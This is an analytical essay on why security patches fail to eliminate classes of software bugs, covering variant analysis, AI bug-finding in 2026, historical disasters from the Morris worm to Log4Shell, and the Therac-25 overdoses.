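Security patches often remove the reported bug but leave similar ones in place, much as Cloudflare's repairs did after 2019. The three views disagree first about how much this matters. A company that kept fixing single bugs for long enough might still eliminate the whole class. Pessimists doubt that vendors will make the effort, advocates of safer design expect programmers to add new bugs in the meantime, and Cook's followers warn that repairs create new faults.

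Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, also studies *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has released a patch. Stone (2022), then on the team, counted 18 that came to light between January and 15 June 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four of those nine closely resembled zero-days from the year before. The share for all of 2022 was lower, at 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. In a second post, Stone (2022) put the share for 2020 at 25%. These are small numbers, and defenders may catch an attack more easily when it resembles an old one, which would inflate the share. But a variant resembles the original flaw much more closely than most flaws in the same class do, so even two-fifths is a poor result.

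A patch can fail to eliminate a class of bug in four ways. It may be incomplete, so the reported bug remains. It may fix that bug but leave the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Other companies may never adopt it. A programmer may also later undo it or make the same mistake again.

### Incomplete patches

Linux developers patched a flaw in XFS, a system for organising files on a disk. The kernel read a count of entries from the disk and trusted it, so an attacker could supply an enormous one. The first patch rejected any count above a maximum. But the code stored the count as a signed number, which can be negative, so a large enough value came out negative and passed the check. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that a second patch followed 18 days later. Apple's programmers made much the same mistake in 2021. They checked that a size in an iPhone display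 component was below a limit but forgot to check that it was above a minimum, and they had to patch the component again after attackers exploited the gap.

Other incomplete patches block the route the demonstration attack used but leave the underlying flaw in place. Stone found this in both Windows and Chrome, where attackers reached the same flaw by a different route.

Estimates of how often fixes fail vary widely. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covered only security fixes in open-source software, as did a study by Qi and colleagues.

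| Study | Fixes examined | How many went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | A sample of fixes made after release | At least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect |
| Li and Paxson | More than 4,000, in 682 projects | 7% were incomplete and nearly 5% harmed the software |
| Qi and colleagues | Patches for 25,113 CVEs | 2.6% were incomplete at first and 0.5% added a bug |

The falling percentages don't mean that developers have improved, because the studies counted different things. Yin and colleagues included every sort of bug. In the hardest sort, where parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, 39% of fixes failed. Qi and colleagues counted a failure only if the US vulnerability database listed more than one patch under the same CVE number. Their figure is a minimum because it leaves out failed fixes that nobody noticed or that received their own number. *Characteristics,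 Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports a gradual decline in the Linux kernel, but based on only 26 faulty fixes.

Some fixes fail because developers don't know the code or are in a hurry. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about their study, adds that developers work to tight deadlines and often don't check whether other places need the same repair.

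Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested patches more directly in *x.js*. They collected working attacks on packages from npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code, and ran each one against the version that the public advisory listed as repaired. In 94 cases, the attack still worked. Some of those advisories may name the wrong version. But for two packages, the attack also worked against the newest release, which users were downloading more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week, respectively.

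### Siblings and variant analysis

Three functions in one Linux source file copied records to ordinary programs without first clearing the memory, so each copy could carry leftover data from the kernel. The fix was one line, but developers had to add it to all three functions. A developer who patched only the first would have left two identical bugs a few hundred lines away. According to Qi and colleagues, such incomplete fixes happen because a bug report often describes only one route of attack.

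Searching for the siblings of a known bug is called *variant analysis*. For the Linux flaw it would go like this:

1. Work out the root cause. "This function leaks memory" is too specific, and the useful version is "code copies a record to a user's program before clearing all of it".
2. Turn the cause into a pattern that a tool can search for. CodeQL, for example, lets a researcher query a program's source code as if it were a database.
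3. Check each match, since some will be harmless.
4. Repair all the siblings together, and keep running the search on new code.

The method depends on how well the researcher defines the pattern to search for. If the pattern is too narrow, the search finds only exact copies of the bug, and if it is too wide, developers get more false alarms than they can handle.

Steve Lipner, who helped design Microsoft's process for secure development, writes in an article for the industry group SAFECode that programmers in the 1970s repaired each reported flaw and looked no further, a practice they called "penetrate and patch". Once a report is public, he writes, other researchers start looking for similar flaws, and a company that hasn't looked first may have to issue what seems like the same update week after week. He also warns that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report, can become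 an expensive form of penetrate and patch.

Variant analysis falls between fixing one bug and eliminating the whole class. It removes many bugs at once, but programmers can still write the mistake in any form its search doesn't recognise.

### Patches that stop at one company

Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, reported in November that the designer of the Mali graphics processor had fixed a flaw in the processor's software, but phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google itself still lacked the patch. Google (2023) described several such cases in its review of 2022. Attackers could use a publicly known flaw against unpatched phones as effectively as a zero-day.

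A fix can also miss some versions of a single project. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where developers have repaired the main copy of the code but not a version that people install. Qi and colleagues found, however, that when a flaw affected several versions or related projects, the last patch usually came within a day of the first. The gap was more than a month in 60 of 753 cases.

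Attackers now often exploit serious flaws well within a month of disclosure. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, and attacks began an average of three days after disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Project Zero is also giving vendors less time. It will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, patched or not, and will shorten that to 30 days from 2028, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*.

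These companies only had to pass on a patch that somebody else had written. Fixing a whole class of bugs takes more work, because a supplier cannot send out an update that parameterises the queries in its customers' own programs.

### A repaired flaw that came back

Two of Stone's nine variants were flaws that developers had fixed and later reintroduced. One was a use after free in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser. In February 2013 developers fixed it with a reference-counted pointer, which counts the parts of the program using a block of memory so that the program doesn't free the block too early. They covered every route to the flaw, added a test and explained the change in detail.

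In December 2016 a programmer tidying the code changed one of these back to an ordinary pointer, with the note "No one was passing ownership." The change was part of an update to 95 files that added more than 1,300 lines and removed more than 1,300 others, far more than a reviewer could check closely. The 2013 test didn't catch the mistake because it tested a different route to the flaw, which was still protected. Apple fixed the flaw again in January 2022, after attackers had found it.

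Stone found no easy answer to what the developers should have done differently in 2013. This strongly supports the second view, because the original repair was about as good as a fix for a single bug can be, yet it still depended on every later programmer understanding why the pointer was there. A compiler like Rust's would have enforced the rule without anyone having to remember it.

### Whether old code runs out of flaws

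Even imperfect repairs could eventually eliminate a class of bugs if programmers stopped adding to it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that repairs were having much effect. His data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically endless.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD by tracing 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the release that introduced each one. They found that 87 were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would explain. But progress was slow. Half of the old flaws that were found had survived for at least 2.6 years, and the researchers estimated with a statistical model that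 about a third of all the old flaws were still undiscovered at the end.

Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were searching for flaws, so some of the fall could be due to waning interest. But when Shi and colleagues extended the study to 2020, the number of known flaws per line still fell with almost every release. The exception was version 5.6, in which new code added nine flaws and researchers found six more in the old code.

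### What AI bug-finding did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Anthropic said progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws. In October The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws.

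Anthropic has reported far more flaws than are known to have been fixed. By May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its public record as quoted by Openwall (2026). By early November, the record held 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Nearly 12,000 of those findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. Schneier had already called the shortage of patches "weird" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

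The record makes the repair effort look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part, while partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without appearing in the record. Open-source maintainers sometimes release a fix without announcing it. Most findings had also not reached a maintainer. In September, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% (about 2,560) had, and even of those, maintainers had fixed only 202, or 8%.

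Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that AI reports used to be mostly nonsense and are now good but very numerous. Many describe ordinary bugs with no effect on security, several people may report the same bug, and few reports include a fix. Each report takes hours or days to assess, while the repair is usually quick. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried to take over some of this checking, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports for six projects.

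None of these counts shows whether the old classes shrank, because nobody seems to have published the number of flaws in each class before and after. The nearest evidence comes from npm, where Afonso and colleagues looked for advisories that reported the same type of flaw in the same package as an earlier one, in a version released after a working patch. Because the earlier patch had to work, most of these repeats are sibling flaws or new mistakes rather than failed repairs. The study covered four types: code injection, command injection, path traversal, and prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters a template that all of a program's objects share.

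| Year | Repeats as a share of advisories |
|---|---|
| Each year to 2024 | 1% to 10% |
| 2025 | 14% |
| January to July 2026 | 45% (125 of 278) |

A single AI agent, OpenClaw, accounts for 50 of the 125. Without it, the 2026 share is 34%, still far higher than in any earlier year.

The rise in repeats may be partly good news. In established libraries, the typical repeat came 2.8 years after the previous advisory, and most of those with long gaps appeared between February and May 2026, as one would expect if AI searches were finding related bugs that developers had overlooked years before. In that case, repeats are rising because people are finding and fixing old bugs. But in AI agents and tools, the typical gap was only 11 days. Their developers may be repeating fresh mistakes, or researchers may be examining popular new programs very closely. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

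### Whether AI-written code brings the classes back

AI models learned to program from code that contains the old mistakes. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models short programming tasks that each had a safe and an unsafe solution. The models produced an unsafe one 45% of the time. The rate was about 20% in tasks that tested for SQL injection, but 86% in those that tested for cross-site scripting. A likely reason is that parameterised queries are now the normal way to write a database command, whereas encoding text for a web page is harder to get right. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are probably out of date.

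There is less evidence from real projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), which draws on a Linux Foundation report, concludes that AI coding tools add to "security debt", the backlog of unrepaired weaknesses. Afonso and colleagues could not link AI-written code to the repeats on npm. Only 12 of the 245 patches they measured in 2026 included any disclosure of AI use, and many programmers don't disclose it.

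AI can also write patches, but not yet dependably. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research that found that about half of AI-generated security patches failed. That rate isn't comparable with Li and Paxson's 7%, because maintainers had already accepted the patches Li and Paxson studied. Maintainers can reject a bad AI patch, but doing so takes up reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

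### When repair outpaces new bugs

A simple calculation shows how these influences combine. Suppose that programmers add *n* flaws of one class each year and repair *r*, and that a fraction *f* of the repairs either fail or create another flaw. The number of flaws falls only if

r × (1 − f) > n

Based on Li and Paxson's figures, *f* would be about 12% under the pessimistic assumption that every harmful fix adds a flaw of the same class. Repairs would then have to exceed new flaws from other sources by about 14% to keep the total steady.

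A hypothetical project starts with 1,000 flaws, and each year its programmers add 120 and repair 130. The number of repairs is fixed in this example because maintainers' time now limits how many flaws they can repair. In the decay model for Android, people instead fix a constant share of the remaining flaws.

| Change to the project | New flaws a year | Repairs a year | Flaws after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
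| None | 120 | 130 | 1,028 |
| AI finds ten times as many flaws, with no extra staff to repair them | 120 | 130 | 1,028 |
| Staff accept twice as many patches, but half don't work | 120 | 260 | 950 |
| Variant analysis adds one sibling for every three repairs | 120 | 173 | 837 |
| AI doubles the amount of new code, with as many flaws per line | 240 | 130 | 1,628 |
| New code is in a language that rules out the class | 0 | 130 | 428 |

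The project's staff try to repair more flaws than they add, but the total still rises because some repairs fail. Variant analysis is enough to reverse the trend unless AI also doubles the amount of new code, in which case the total would still rise by about 87 a year. Preventing new flaws has the largest effect, though hundreds of old ones remain after five years and still need repair.

OpenBSD's record suggests that careful developers can keep reducing the number of flaws per line for two decades while still writing in C. This is evidence against the claim that only a change of design makes a class of bug less common. But OpenBSD's developers had not eliminated buffer overflows by 2020, and few projects have maintainers with as much time or interest in security.

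## Whether a disaster is what brings the change

OpenBSD's maintainers searched for flaws for two decades without waiting for an emergency. Most companies give security less attention in ordinary times, and many engineers believe that only a disaster changes this. Another explanation is that companies adopt a safer method once it becomes cheap or profitable, with or without a disaster. Both explanations predict improvement after a famous failure, so improvement alone is not evidence for one over the other.

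### What a fair test needs

A quiet year after a disaster is weak evidence of change because it may be luck, as Cloudflare's quiet months in 2026 may have been. To credit the disaster, we need evidence that a remedy already existed, and that the company wasn't using it before the disaster but adopted it reasonably soon afterwards. Similar companies that escaped the disaster should have adopted it later or not at all. This last condition is the hardest to check, because a famous disaster also frightens companies it didn't touch. If an unharmed rival copies the remedy at once, the comparison will understate the disaster's effect.

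### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one Unix computer to another. It spread partly through "finger", a service that showed who was logged in to a machine. The service read each request with a C function called `gets`, which keeps copying until the line ends, even if it runs out of room. The worm sent 536 bytes to a space of 512, and the extra bytes let it take over the service. It often infected the same machine repeatedly, until the machine was too slow to use. It reached perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet, though that figure was partly a guess. US government auditors estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

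The C library already included `fgets`, which does the same job as `gets` but takes a maximum length, so programmers could repair finger within days. Within weeks DARPA had also funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future emergencies. But the committee writing the first official C standard kept `gets` when it finished in 1989, a year after the worm. Its successors removed the function in 2011, but programmers could still cause overflows with `strcpy`.

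The worm therefore led to a quick repair and a lasting emergency service, but no visible change to the programming language. It ran on only two makes of computer, so other manufacturers could serve as a comparison, but there seems to be no record of whether they cleaned up their code later than the makers of the affected computers did.

### Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Microsoft's change of course

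Between 2001 and 2003, three worms spread through buffer overflows in Microsoft products. Microsoft had already released a patch each time.

| Worm | Harm | Age of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | About 359,000 web servers infected in under 14 hours | About a month |
| Slammer, January 2003 | About 75,000 machines infected, most within ten minutes; some cash machines stopped working | Six months |
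| Blaster, August 2003 | At least 8 million PCs infected, by Microsoft's later estimate | Under a month |

In September 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, the research firm Gartner advised companies to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In a January 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The company then stopped developing Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took training and reviewed code. In 2004 it made a fuller process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory. Teams had to work out likely attacks during design, avoid a list of dangerous C functions, run automated checks and pass a final review.

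Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, the first version to go through the review, against 62 for Windows 2000 over a comparable period. Comparing Microsoft with Oracle is a fairer test, because Oracle had suffered no such worm. David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw that Slammer used, counted the vulnerabilities that outside researchers found in the two companies' database products between December 2000 and November 2006, and found 59 in Microsoft's and 233 in Oracle's. However, Litchfield was a persistent critic of Oracle and searched its products hard. Microsoft had also reviewed its database before Slammer struck, so if a disaster led to the lower count, it was Code Red, which hit a different product.

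The best evidence that a disaster changed Microsoft's behaviour is its response to the Blaster worm. Windows XP had shipped with a firewall since 2001, but it was off by default. If it had been on, it would have kept Blaster out of most home PCs. Microsoft turned it on by default in August 2004, a year after the worm. Apple, whose customers had suffered nothing similar, kept shipping Macs with the firewall off, although Macs also had fewer services open to the network. The firewall case therefore meets all three conditions, but the last one imperfectly.

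Not all of Microsoft's other improvements started with the worms. Microsoft added stack canaries to its compiler in February 2002, only a month after Gates's memo, so engineers must have begun the work before the memo. Outside researchers had published the technique in 1998.

Windows still had memory errors after all this. Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017 both spread through memory errors in Windows file sharing, and WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Microsoft had again released a patch before each attack. A firewall and a review process made such worms rarer, but a quarter of a century after Code Red, Windows is still written mostly in C and C++, which allow these errors.

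### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt traffic. A visitor could check that the connection was alive by sending a short message, which OpenSSL would send back. The visitor also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't verify it, so anyone who sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000 also got back whatever was next to that byte in memory.

When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in April 2014, about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Attackers used it to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from Canada's revenue agency. Security consultants blamed it for the theft of 4.5 million patients' details from an American hospital group.

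Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within weeks of the bug's disclosure, about a dozen technology companies had each pledged at least $100,000 a year to a fund for essential open-source projects. In a 2020 study of the project's records from before and after Heartbleed, James Walden found that monthly code changes had tripled by the end of 2016. The developers had also simplified the code and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden pointed out that few vulnerabilities had been found before Heartbleed because few people were looking for them.

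This is one of the few direct studies of how a disaster changed a software project, and it strongly supports the view that the disaster caused the change. The funding arrived too soon after Heartbleed to be a coincidence. Cheaper tools also contributed. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a new, free fuzzer could have found Heartbleed in about six hours.

However, the developers kept writing OpenSSL in C, and in 2022 they disclosed two new buffer overflows in code about a year old. Other companies made the same kind of mistake, an out-of-bounds read. Cloudflare leaked fragments of its customers' traffic in 2017, and in 2023 criminals used a similar flaw in Citrix's network equipment to take over users' sessions.

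### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record events. It replaced special expressions in the recorded text with values, and one kind of expression made it fetch an object from another server. An attacker could type such an expression into a login form. If the program recorded the failed login, Log4j contacted the attacker's server and could run the attacker's code. This was another case of injection, since the library treated outside text as an instruction. Developers added the feature in 2013, and speakers at a major security conference explained the danger of such fetches in 2016.

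The Log4j flaw became public in December 2021. Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents. The board's *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* describes the response as one of the most intensive in the history of computer security. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure* adds that few organisations could respond as fast as they needed to. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding, though attackers exploited the flaw less than experts had predicted. Much of the known burden was therefore the work of repairing systems.

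Log4j's volunteers changed the design within a week. Their first patch was incomplete, but the second stopped the library from interpreting expressions in log messages at all. Emergency repairs elsewhere went less smoothly. Computer Weekly's *Log4Shell on its way to becoming endemic* notes that Amazon's cloud business had to fix its own Log4Shell patches because they had left its services open to further attack.

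The new design reached users much more slowly. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to survive for "a decade or longer", according to McKeon's *Cyber Safety Review Board Declares Log4j An "Endemic Vulnerability"*. Sonatype, which distributes Java libraries, found in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. The same mistake turned up in October 2022 in Commons Text, another Apache Software Foundation library, which also interpreted expressions in text that might come from a stranger.

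Log4j's maintainers in 2021 were unpaid volunteers, as OpenSSL's largely had been when Heartbleed was discovered in 2014, and much of the world relied on both libraries. The fund created after Heartbleed had helped OpenSSL and a few other projects, but Log4j attracted comparable attention only after its own disaster, as we would expect if the disaster itself brought the help.

| Disaster | Early response | Change that removed the class | Delay |
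|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Patches in days, coordination centre in weeks | Removal of `gets` from standard C, which covers only part of the class | 23 years |
| Windows worms | Memo six months after Code Red | None across Windows so far | Over 25 years |
| Heartbleed | Funding in weeks | None in OpenSSL so far | Over 12 years |
| Log4Shell | Patches in days | Redesign of Log4j | A week in the library, perhaps a decade among users |

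The delay depended mainly on how much work the fix required. Log4j's developers could delete a feature that few people needed, whereas Microsoft would have had to replace tens of millions of lines of code. None of the three older disasters quickly led to a change of programming language, which requires a lot of work.

### Rockets, airlines and drug companies

Researchers have studied learning from failure more systematically in other industries. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, organisations kept an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

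Their main example is the space shuttle. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that little investigation followed, because the mission succeeded. A few months later foam broke off Columbia, which was destroyed with its crew of seven. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes. The fault was the same both times, so the harm explains the different response.

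The statistical result is less secure than the illustration. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that use a doubtful method, which estimates the chance of failure from the running totals of past successes and failures. In a series of 1,000 launches that each have a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before, successes accumulate until the next failure. So among launches with the same number of past failures, the one that fails always has the most past successes. The method therefore makes past successes appear to raise the chance of failure, and compensates by making past failures appear to lower it. In simulations with no learning, it produced a significant effect about half the time or more.

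The same paper applied a better method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants, checking how patients fared just after another patient at the same centre had died. It found no sign of learning. If a patient died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying that soon was about 0.7 percentage points higher, against a base rate of roughly 1%. This makes Madsen and Desai's percentages hard to rely on, though it doesn't refute their findings, because their model differed in its details.

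The launch industry's overall record is another reason for doubt. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, by Todd, Feast and colleagues, reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail, a rate that has not improved significantly in fifty years. New companies' failure rate falls from 57% on their second launch to 33% on their third, but The Space Review attributes this as much to weak companies giving up as to learning.

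Airlines offer evidence closer to the question of repeated failures. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 1,781 yearly records of individual airlines. They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured their variety as

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of causes that belong to type *i*. An airline whose accidents all had the same type of cause scores zero, and one with four equally common types scores 1.39.

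Airlines with more varied accidents over the previous three years had fewer accidents afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in variety across accidents was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of past accidents was associated with only about 0.2 fewer.

One airline executive's story suggests why it helps when failures vary. A pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a mechanic forgot to replace covers on two engines. Managers looked for a link and realised that both men had been hurrying because the airline so strongly emphasised leaving on time. If both accidents had involved de-icing, managers might only have blamed the pilots.

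The study's most relevant finding for software is that airlines that had had more accidents with a given type of cause were no less likely to have that type again, except when the accidents had a single cause. This fits Cook's claim that most disasters require several flaws at once, and it suggests that companies learn best from failures simple enough to have one obvious remedy. Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window instead of lifetime totals, so the objection to the launch study applies less to theirs. The largest airlines did not benefit from variety, but seemed to improve through better technology and other airlines' experience.

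An organisation may learn from a serious error and later forget the lesson. Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied 146 drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of them had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug. Those companies then applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing. The effect wore off as staff left, new executives arrived and people grew complacent after years without a serious error. The study measured where companies put their effort, so it doesn't show that the extra testing prevented errors.

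### What carries over to software

When a rocket explodes, its maker loses the rocket and the failure is public. A software company may learn of a breach months later, and most of the loss may fall on its customers. The pressure to learn is therefore probably weaker in software than in any of these three industries. However, a software company can build a lesson into a compiler or a default setting, where it continues to apply after the people who remember the disaster have left. The drug companies' extra caution depended on managers continuing to care.

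I know of no study that follows many software companies and compares those that had a disaster with those that did not.

The closest evidence is Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study of 2,386 American healthcare organisations, which buy most of their software. Those that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested after one, but well-run organisations may be more likely to invest early. In *Exploring the extent of similarities in software failures across industries using LLMs*, Detloff (2024) used a language model to sort news reports of failures. Security flaws were the most common type in six of seven industries. The study describes which failures reach the news, but it doesn't follow any company over time.

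### Large IT projects

Robert Charette, a risk consultant, has written about failed IT projects for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum since 2005. He covers organisations that spent heavily on a new system and got little or nothing. His article *Why Software Fails* describes a $170 million case-file system that the FBI never used, and an air-traffic-control upgrade that the US government abandoned in 1994 after spending 13 years and more than $2.6 billion on it.

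Ten years later, Charette and Joshua Romero reviewed the magazine's cases in IEEE Spectrum's *Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures* and concluded that the causes had hardly changed. These causes included unrealistic goals, badly defined requirements and commercial pressure. In the magazine's *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025), Charette writes that success rates have not markedly improved in two decades, while worldwide IT spending has more than tripled after inflation, to $5.6 trillion a year. He says the overwhelming majority of failures involve avoidable, long-documented causes. He doesn't expect AI coding tools to help much, because he blames management and office politics more than programming.

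Charette and Romero chose their cases by hand and acknowledged that nobody has a complete database, so they could not say whether failures had become more frequent. Causes such as "unrealistic goals" also have no single remedy that an outsider could check. These projects are therefore weak evidence of recurrence in the strict sense, but better evidence that repeated, expensive and well-publicised disasters do not bring improvement by themselves when there is no tool or default setting to adopt.

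### When the safer way is also the cheaper one

Some kinds of failure have become less common without a disaster to explain the timing. From the late 1990s, many companies wrote their business software in Java and similar languages, mainly because programmers could work faster and run the same program on different machines. These languages also ruled out most memory errors. Google's Android programmers likewise found that Rust both saved them time and prevented flaws.

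Web encryption is a better test, because the alarm and the fall in price came years apart. Sites used to send login details unencrypted, so others on the same Wi-Fi could read them. In 2010 a browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over other customers' accounts with a click. Facebook and Twitter responded by encrypting all their pages over the next three years, but most small sites did not. The certificates needed for encryption usually cost money, and owners had to install and renew them by hand.

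In late 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. Browsers then began labeling unencrypted pages "not secure". The share of page loads using encryption rose from under 40% to about 81% by early 2020. Companies with large security teams had adopted encryption in response to Firesheep, but the others waited until it was free and going without it was embarrassing.

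Cost also explains why some disasters brought quick changes. After Blaster, Microsoft only had to change a default setting. CrowdStrike already released its programs in stages, so after the 2024 outage it could do the same with its rule files. Both remedies were cheap, and the disasters determined when the companies adopted them. Where the remedy was expensive, as with memory errors in Windows, companies spent money on patches, training and reviews instead.

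The two explanations overlap because a disaster can change what is profitable. Gartner's advice in 2001 threatened Microsoft with the loss of customers, which made insecure software more expensive to sell. But a disaster has this effect only if customers can leave or the vendor has to pay for the damage, and software contracts usually limit how much a vendor must pay.

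## Whether outside investigation, certification and liability prevent repeats

Most software companies investigate their own failures, and their contracts spare them much of the cost. Makers of airliners and radiotherapy machines, by contrast, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a product, and the regulator can order changes or a recall if the product kills somebody. If such rules prevent repeated failures, these two industries should have fewer of them.

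### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A normal single dose is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is therefore *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which Leveson and Turner (1993) assembled from lawsuits and regulators' files.

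| Date and place | Estimated dose and harm | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 rads; patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Said the suspected fault was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 rads; severe hip damage | Blamed a switch and modified the machines |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Smaller overdose; patient needed skin grafts | Said the machine could not have done it |
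| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 rads; patient died after five months | Found nothing and suggested an electrical fault |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads in AECL's later test; patient died within three weeks | Reproduced the fault once the hospital explained how |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Patient died in April | Found a second programming error |

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if the settings were unsafe, whatever the software did. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained.

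After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers could not make the machine fail again. They suspected a switch that reported the position of the turntable, a rotating part that puts different equipment in the beam's path for electrons and for X-rays. They changed how the machine read the switches and claimed that this made it safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson and Turner point out that AECL also admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that it could only suspect the cause. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns three months after the modification, staff there ruled out the machine as the cause, partly because of AECL's safety claim.

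The real cause of the Tyler accidents emerged because Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, and the operator kept retyping her entries until the machine failed again. It was a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved on to the end of the form. The program set the beam to X-ray strength and began adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
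2. Within those eight seconds she went back, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the end of the form.
3. One part of the program read the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. This removed the metal that weakens and spreads the much stronger beam used to make X-rays.
4. The part that controlled the beam had already read the "x" and did not look again. When the operator started the treatment, the patient received the strong beam with nothing in its way.

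Only fast typists could trigger the fault, which is why AECL's engineers had missed it. AECL first told hospitals to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a proper plan. AECL was still revising the plan when a different error caused the second Yakima overdose. The program marked the turntable for checking by adding one to a counter that could not go above 255. On every 256th pass the counter returned to zero, which meant "no check needed". An operator who pressed a button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong place. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

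AECL recalled its Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. In 1993, Leveson and Turner wrote that they knew of no further overdoses.

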